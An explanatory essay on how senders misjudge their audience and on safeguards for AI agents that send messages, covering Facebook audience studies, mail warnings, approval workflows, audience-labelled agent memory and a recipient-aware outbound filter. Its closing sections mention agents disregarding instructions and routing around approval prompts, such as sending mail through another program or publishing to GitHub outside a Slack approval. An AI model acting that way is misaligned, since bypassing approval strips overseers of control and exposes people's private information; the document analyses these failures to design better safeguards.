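People guess their audience badly even when they chose the possible readers themselves. *Quantifying the Invisible Audience in Social Networks* (Bernstein, Bakshy and colleagues, 2013) compared Facebook users' guesses with the company's records. All the users shared only with friends. The researchers asked 589 of them to open a recent post and guess how many people had seen it, and asked another 542 how many people usually saw what they shared. Facebook counted a post as seen if it stayed on a person's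 screen for at least 0.9 seconds.

The median guess for a single post was 20 people, but the median true audience was 78. The typical guess was 27% of that person's actual audience. People who answered the general question did little better. Their median guess was 50, but a median of 180 friends had seen at least one of their posts that month. People with larger audiences didn't reliably guess higher, since audience size explained only 4% of the variation in guesses.

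When asked how they arrived at the number, 23% said they had guessed. Another 21% based it on likes and comments, and one person gave the formula "number of people who liked it x4". Only 2% mentioned their privacy settings, which determine who can open a post. None of the other methods was more accurate than guessing.

The survey asked who had seen a post, a smaller group than everyone who could see it. Respondents had a median of 335 friends, and someone with that many could know they all had access and still reasonably expect only 20 to notice the post. The results therefore show that people picture far fewer readers than they get, but not that they forget who has access. Bernstein and colleagues point to earlier research that people adjust what they say to the audience they imagine.

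Only 15 of 580 respondents wanted fewer readers than they thought they had, and nearly half wanted more. This is awkward for anyone designing a warning about audience size, because most people who see it won't want to change anything.

### Reminders before posting

A reminder is more useful to someone who is about to post something they will regret. In *From Facebook Regrets to Facebook Privacy Nudges*, Wang, Leon and colleagues asked 321 Facebook users whether they had ever regretted a post, and 66 (21%) had. These users, and respondents to a second survey of people with regrets, described several kinds of mistakes. One man posted party photos and then realised that his profile was public. Another respondent complained about work although their managers were among their Facebook friends. A woman uploading a video of her daughter's first steps accidentally selected a sex tape as well.

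Showing these people their audience would probably have helped the man with the party photos, and might have made the angry employee stop and think. It would not have helped the woman, who, like the soldier with the Afghan spreadsheet, needed to check which files she had selected.

The researchers changed Facebook's web page to show cues about a post's audience and to delay publishing. In a three-week trial with 21 people, they found no statistically significant effect on what people posted. After looking at participants individually, they concluded that the changes had helped only some of them.

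Wang, Leon and colleagues (2014) then ran a longer trial, with 28 users over six weeks. They reported in *A field trial of privacy nudges for facebook* that audience reminders could prevent unintended disclosures without being much of a burden. Participants were more divided on the delay, which they described as both helpful and annoying. Some found the changes unnecessary or intrusive.

Trials this small can miss a useful effect. Suppose 28 people make 28 regrettable posts in six weeks without a reminder and 19 in another six weeks with one. That is a third fewer, but with numbers this low, chance alone could easily produce the difference. The lack of a significant result in the three-week trial is therefore weak evidence that reminders don't work. The evidence for the later trial's positive conclusion is also weak, because that trial was small too and relied partly on participants' own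 opinions.

The trials support showing who the audience is more than they support adding a delay. A delay interrupts everyone, including people with nothing to reconsider, and gives them no new information. It helps an agent even less, because waiting ten seconds doesn't change what the agent knows.

*Not all my friends are friends* (Ghosh, 2021) tested reminders about groups within the audience in a six-week study of 35 people who shared their location on Facebook. Naming groups seems sensible for email too. "4,000 people, including 300 contractors" is more useful to a sender than the total alone, because the contractors may be the reason to leave out a line about sick leave.

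### Warnings in mail programs

Outlook can show one notice when a message is addressed to a large group, by default more than 25 people, and another when it is going outside the organisation. Gmail can warn work users who are about to reply to an outsider they don't normally write to. These notices appear before the first message is sent, whereas Microsoft's protection against reply-all storms can't stop that message.

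Public figures on how often these notices change what people do are hard to find. The notices' main weakness is probably that people stop reading them. In a hypothetical example, an employee who writes six messages a day to outsiders would see 1,320 external warnings in a year of 220 working days. If two of those messages were mistakes, the other 1,318 warnings would be false alarms, and the employee would have learned to ignore them long before the first real one.

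Limiting warnings to unfamiliar recipients, as Gmail does, makes each warning more informative. If this limit cut the total to 100 warnings and still covered both mistakes, one warning in 50 would be worth acting on. But the program would give no warning when the wrong recipient was someone the user often wrote to, such as a customer with the same first name as a colleague.

Agents also don't receive Outlook's notices unless their developers have added the look-up for them, so an organisation that switches on every warning may cover the emails its employees write themselves but not those their AI assistants send.

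### Drafts and approvals

Companies can put a person between the agent and the reader. A draft-only agent writes messages but can't send them. Other agents can send messages but must wait for approval, either every time or only when the audience is large or includes outsiders.

Having an agent save an email as a draft has the practical advantage that Outlook can check the recipients and display its usual notices when the user opens it there. The user then has the same information before sending as if they had written the message. An approval button in the agent's own chat window bypasses these checks and notices unless the developer has rebuilt them there.

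A draft is private only if it is stored somewhere private. On GitHub, anyone can read a draft pull request in a public repository. Outsiders could also download Anthropic's draft blog files. A company that restricts an agent to drafts therefore has to check who can open the folder, page or repository where the agent keeps them.

Asking for approval before every send covers all the agent's messages, but it relies on people to keep reading them. If an agent sends 40 messages a day, checking each one carefully for 30 seconds takes 20 minutes. Most will be fine, so the person checking will get quicker and may eventually approve them by reflex. Grok Bot's approval rule didn't keep Shane Mac's bank balances out of his work chat, though it may not have applied in that case. It is unclear whether the later fix changed the rule.

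If only four of the 40 messages are going to large or external audiences, asking about those four would take two minutes, and the person would have more reason to look at each. This works only if the sending tool counts the readers itself. If the model decides whether an audience is large enough to ask about, an agent that hasn't checked who is on the list will see one ordinary address and send. The tool should also ask when it can't get a count.

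A rule based on audience size and the presence of outsiders would still have missed the bank balances, which went to a small group of colleagues. It would also have let an agent email a manager about an employee's job search. Those recipients are wrong because of what the messages contain, which a tool that only counts recipients can't detect. A company could also require approval for anything drawn from certain sources, such as a bank account, whoever receives it.

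### A prompt that shows only an address

Suppose an agent asks its user, "Send this status update to db-updates?" The user sees the text, the address and two buttons. The agent didn't know that the list had 4,000 members, and the user can't tell from the prompt. A user who approves the message takes responsibility for it without knowing how many people will receive it, and if it causes trouble, the log will show that a human authorised it.

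Approval of this kind can make both the user and the agent less careful. The user may assume the agent has checked the address, since it had access to the directory. The agent or its designer may skip the check because a person will look at the message anyway.

A good reply to this argument is that the person may know who is on the list. Someone who has worked in a department for ten years will often know that "db-updates" goes to the whole company, and may also know things no directory would show, such as which member is about to leave for a competitor. That person needs only the address, and asking them is better than any look-up.

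This reply is right about familiar lists, but mistakes are likely to involve lists with misleading names, which the approver will know least about. The NHS administrator didn't know who was on her list, even though she had created it herself. An approver who has used a list for years can also be wrong about it, because a list that had eight members last year may have gained a few hundred since.

Suppose 100 messages are addressed to lists that are far too large. If approvers recognise half of the lists, a prompt that shows only the address stops at most 50 of the messages. If the tool can also show a member count for 40 of the lists they don't recognise, and approvers act on what they see, the prompt stops 90. The remaining ten messages are addressed to hidden lists, and for those the prompt should state that the number of readers is unknown.

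A better prompt for the status update would be: "db-updates has 4,012 members, 300 of them contractors. The message mentions a colleague's sick leave." The member count comes from the directory, so it is fairly reliable. The remark about sick leave comes from a model, which may miss the line or flag too many harmless ones. The prompt should show the two separately, so that users don't take a missing remark as a guarantee that the message contains nothing sensitive.

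### Memory that records who was present

Approval applies to a finished message. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, September 2026) describes a system that acts earlier, by controlling what an agent can remember while it talks to particular people. The paper is about a personal assistant that takes part in many conversations for one owner and keeps what it learns in a single memory. Without some control, a fact the assistant heard from one person can turn up in its conversation with another.

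Suppose the assistant belongs to Ana. Ben, an engineer, tells Ana in a private chat that he is ill. In a separate chat, Ana, Ben and Carl agree to move the database on Thursday.

1. **It labels each fact when storing it.** The label lists everyone who was present, so Ben's illness gets the label {Ana, Ben} and the database move gets {Ana, Ben, Carl}. The names come from the messaging service's own account identifiers, and the model has no say in them. If the system can't tell who was present, it refuses to store the fact.
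2. **It works out labels for summaries.** If the assistant combines the two facts in one summary, the label contains only the people who appear on both, {Ana, Ben}. The system can also keep a separate summary for each audience, so that Carl doesn't lose the half he is entitled to. When it has lost track of where part of a summary came from, it suppresses the summary.
3. **It filters memory before each call to the model.** If V is the set of people in the current conversation and A is the set on a fact's label, the fact may enter the model's input only if V ⊆ A, meaning that everyone present is on the label. In a chat between Ana and Carl, the assistant gets the database date, but neither the illness nor the combined summary.
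4. **It widens a label only by an explicit decision.** Ana can permit the assistant to use one particular fact with a further set of people. A summary made from that fact doesn't inherit the permission.

The system checks each permitted set separately. If Ana permits the database date for {Ana, Dana} and for {Ana, Carl}, the assistant may use it with Dana or with Carl. It may not use the date in a chat with both of them, because neither set contains everyone present. This will sometimes seem pedantic, but it stops the system from combining permissions to reach an audience that nobody approved.

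Filtering stored facts before the model runs has a clear advantage over telling the model to be discreet, because a model can't repeat a fact it never received, as in Zhang's tests with fictional characters.

### What the memory labels achieved

Liu built two versions of the memory, one with a simple store and one organised as a graph, and tested them on 10,000 computer-generated histories of group conversations. Neither version put a forbidden item into any of the 200,000 inputs it assembled. An ordinary memory that selected facts only by relevance put at least one forbidden item into 82% of its inputs.

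The zero is what the design guarantees if the software works and the labels are right, so the test mainly shows that the software had no obvious holes. The more interesting result concerns usefulness. Liu measured how much of the permitted evidence for a question appeared among the first five items that each memory retrieved:

| Memory | Permitted evidence among the first five items | Any forbidden items? |
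|---|---|---|
| Searches everything | 67.4% | Yes, in 82% of inputs |
| Keeps every conversation separate | 74.0% | No |
| Searches everything, then removes forbidden items from the top 20 | 97.2% | No |
| Audience labels, either version | 97.2% | No |

The labels improved the search because facts about other people no longer competed for the five places. For one type of question, the unrestricted memory found 97% of the permitted evidence when there were no such facts, but only 62% when there were eight. Keeping a separate memory for each conversation was safe, but lost facts that a person had heard in other conversations. With labels, the assistant could still remind Carl in private of something he had heard in a group.

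In the third row of the table, removing forbidden items after an ordinary search did exactly as well, because the histories never had enough irrelevant facts to fill all 20 places. A company with a large archive might see a difference, but the test doesn't show one.

Liu had less evidence about the assistant's answers. The assistant substituted a fact about the wrong person in 7 of 9,984 answers with the unrestricted memory and in none with the labels. These errors were too rare for Liu's planned statistical test to confirm an improvement. A single template-based generator produced all the histories, and AI models judged the answers. When Liu tested the memories on existing collections of conversations, every method performed equally well because those collections had no facts belonging to competing audiences.

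The rule also doesn't account for who will receive what an agent sends, and sending is where agents most often cause trouble. When Ana talks to her assistant alone, everything in memory may enter the model's input, because she is the only person present and is on every label. If she then asks it to send a status update to "db-updates", the information about Ben's illness is available to the model that writes the email. Liu treats the authorisation of actions such as sending as out of scope. A developer could close the gap by writing the email in a separate call to the model, with the email's recipients counted as the people present, but the system would then have to know who they are.

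### When the service reports only a list

Liu doesn't mention mailing lists, but the paper's rules determine most of what should happen with them. The paper treats an audience as a set of people and a group as only the place where they meet. The system matches each address to a single participant and treats an uncertain match as unresolved. There are therefore three possible outcomes when the assistant writes to "db-updates".

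At best, the system looks up the list's members in the directory and uses the full set. Ben's illness would then stay out because about 3,999 of them are not on its label. The database date, which only three people discussed, would also stay out unless Ana permitted its use for this audience. Her permission would name each member individually, so it would no longer cover the list once someone new joined.

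If the directory hides the members, the system should treat the readers as unknown and use only public facts. This is safe but not very helpful, as the assistant would have little to put in a status update. Liu tested this policy in a small study of faulty identity information. A system that carried on despite the faults exposed forbidden facts in 11 of 13 opportunities. Falling back to public facts exposed none, but withheld information in 15 of the 43 cases where the reader was entitled to it.

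The danger is that the system mistakes the list for a person. A group address looks like any other address, so a simple matching program could create a participant called "db-updates" and put that name on labels. Everything the assistant wrote to the list would then seem to have one reader. Liu warns that the system will apply its rule even when the identity is wrong, which makes matching addresses to people the part most worth investing in. For mail, the system must first check whether an address belongs to a group.

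Changes in membership cause a milder problem. If a ninth person joins a project of eight, none of the old labels include them, so the assistant can't use anything it stored from the group's earlier discussions, even though many chat tools would let the newcomer scroll back and read them. Ana would have to approve the old facts for the new group, perhaps one by one, and might well be tempted to approve them all without looking.

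### Changing a message to suit its recipient

A filter on outgoing messages can protect facts that have already reached the agent. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), Ogundoyin and Ikram tested such a filter for systems in which several agents pass work to each other. Each added agent is another possible reader. Across 485 scenarios, the share with some unauthorised disclosure stayed between 61% and 63%, regardless of the number of agents or how the researchers connected them. But the share in which protected information reached an added agent rose from zero, with no added agents, to as much as 52%. Shane Mac's bank balances also passed through a second bot.

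The filter, RECONS, handles each message in three stages. It first searches the text for protected values, using fixed patterns for things like account numbers, a program that recognises names, and a language model for facts expressed in ordinary prose. It then consults a policy that lists who may receive each value. If the recipient is on the list, the value goes through untouched. Otherwise the filter changes it in a way that suits its type:

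- An account number becomes a different number in the same format, which someone with the key can turn back.
- A name becomes a pseudonym, always the same one, so that readers can still follow who did what.
- A language model rewrites sensitive prose, such as a mention of a lawsuit, and the filter deletes the passage if three attempts fail.

The researchers compared it with Presidio, an open-source tool that finds and removes personal data, and with blanket redaction, which removes every protected value it detects regardless of who will read it. They also ran RECONS with a simpler policy that listed the values anyone could receive and ignored the actual recipient. "Meaning kept" in the table is a score on a sample of 120 values for how much of the meaning survived:

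| Method | Forbidden values that got through | Permitted values that arrived | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 35.5% | 34.7% | 97.3% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% | 99.3% |
| RECONS | 29.3% | 94.1% | 83.5% |
| RECONS, ignoring the recipient | 29.8% | 100% | Not reported |

Without any filter, 96.7% of forbidden values got through. RECONS stopped about as many forbidden values as blanket redaction did and delivered far more of what recipients were supposed to get, which is the paper's main claim for it. The evidence is weaker than the percentages make it seem, because only 303 of the 34,884 values in the test were permitted, and they came from 10 of the 405 scenarios. RECONS delivered about 285 of the permitted values, and blanket redaction delivered about 62.

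The last row also weakens the case for checking the recipient. Doing so stopped roughly 190 more forbidden values but blocked about 18 permitted ones. That may be worthwhile, but most of the improvement over blanket redaction came from having a policy about which values were permitted. The paper also reports that 0% of permitted values arrived without a filter, although an unfiltered message should deliver all of them. Unless the scoring followed some unstated rule, this looks like an error and is a reason to treat that column with care.

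It is hard to judge how much useful content RECONS loses. It scored lower than blanket redaction for keeping meaning, and only 69.1% for sensitive prose, which it rewrites or deletes. But blanket redaction removes information and still scored 99.3%, so the score probably reflects how smoothly the sentences read. Ogundoyin and Ikram accept that it doesn't measure whether a reader could finish the task, which is what an office would want to know.

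Nearly all the remaining leaks (95.5%) involved values that the filter did not detect. The filter did worst on sensitive prose, such as a remark that an engineer is off sick. It missed 55.7% of forbidden values in such prose, compared with 23.3% of those with a fixed format, such as account numbers. Better rules about recipients would not prevent these leaks, because the filter does not identify the text as sensitive.

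Email poses a further obstacle because RECONS identified the recipient in only two of the seven channels it watched (messages between agents and reads of shared memory). Agents send email through tool calls, which the filter treats as having no recipient, so it falls back on the simpler policy. Tool calls had the highest leakage of any channel, at 43.9%. A developer could have the filter read the address from the call's "to" field. But "db-updates" is one name for 4,000 people, so the filter would still need the directory look-up that the agent failed to make.

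### Which failure each safeguard addresses

The safeguards work against different mistakes, so a company that has suffered one kind of leak could easily buy protection against another.

| Safeguard | Audience unknown | Audience misjudged | Instruction disregarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience warning | Helps if the count is right and the sender reads it | May prompt second thoughts | No help |
| Draft-only use | Helps if the person sees who will receive the message | Helps if the person reads the text | Helps while the agent has no other way to send |
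| Approval showing only an address | Helps only if the person knows the list | Helps if the person reads the text | Helps if the agent can't bypass it |
| Approval showing the readers | Helps if the count is right | Helps more, since the person can compare text and readers | Helps if the agent can't bypass it |
| Audience-bound memory | Withholds stored facts when it knows that it can't identify the readers | Withholds facts the readers weren't present for | Helps only with facts the model never received |
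| Recipient-conditioned filter | Little help, as it needs to know the recipient | Helps with values it detects and the policy covers | Helps with the same values, if the message passes through it |

The memory labels and the filter both replace the model's judgement with a rule, and the rules are cruder than good judgement. A label records who heard a fact, but whether it is proper to repeat that fact depends on more than who already knows it. If Ben told Ana about his illness in front of a colleague, the labels would let the assistant bring it up in a performance review with the same people, even if the colleague would be shocked to hear it there. The filter's policy could forbid this, but somebody has to write that policy. The test scenarios came with a list of who may see what, which few offices have.

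When an agent disregards instructions, the most important feature of a safeguard is that the agent can't bypass it. An approval prompt attached to the Slack tool would not have appeared when OpenAI's model published its result on GitHub. Similarly, an email agent with a command line could send the status update through another program without anyone pressing the approval button in the chat window.
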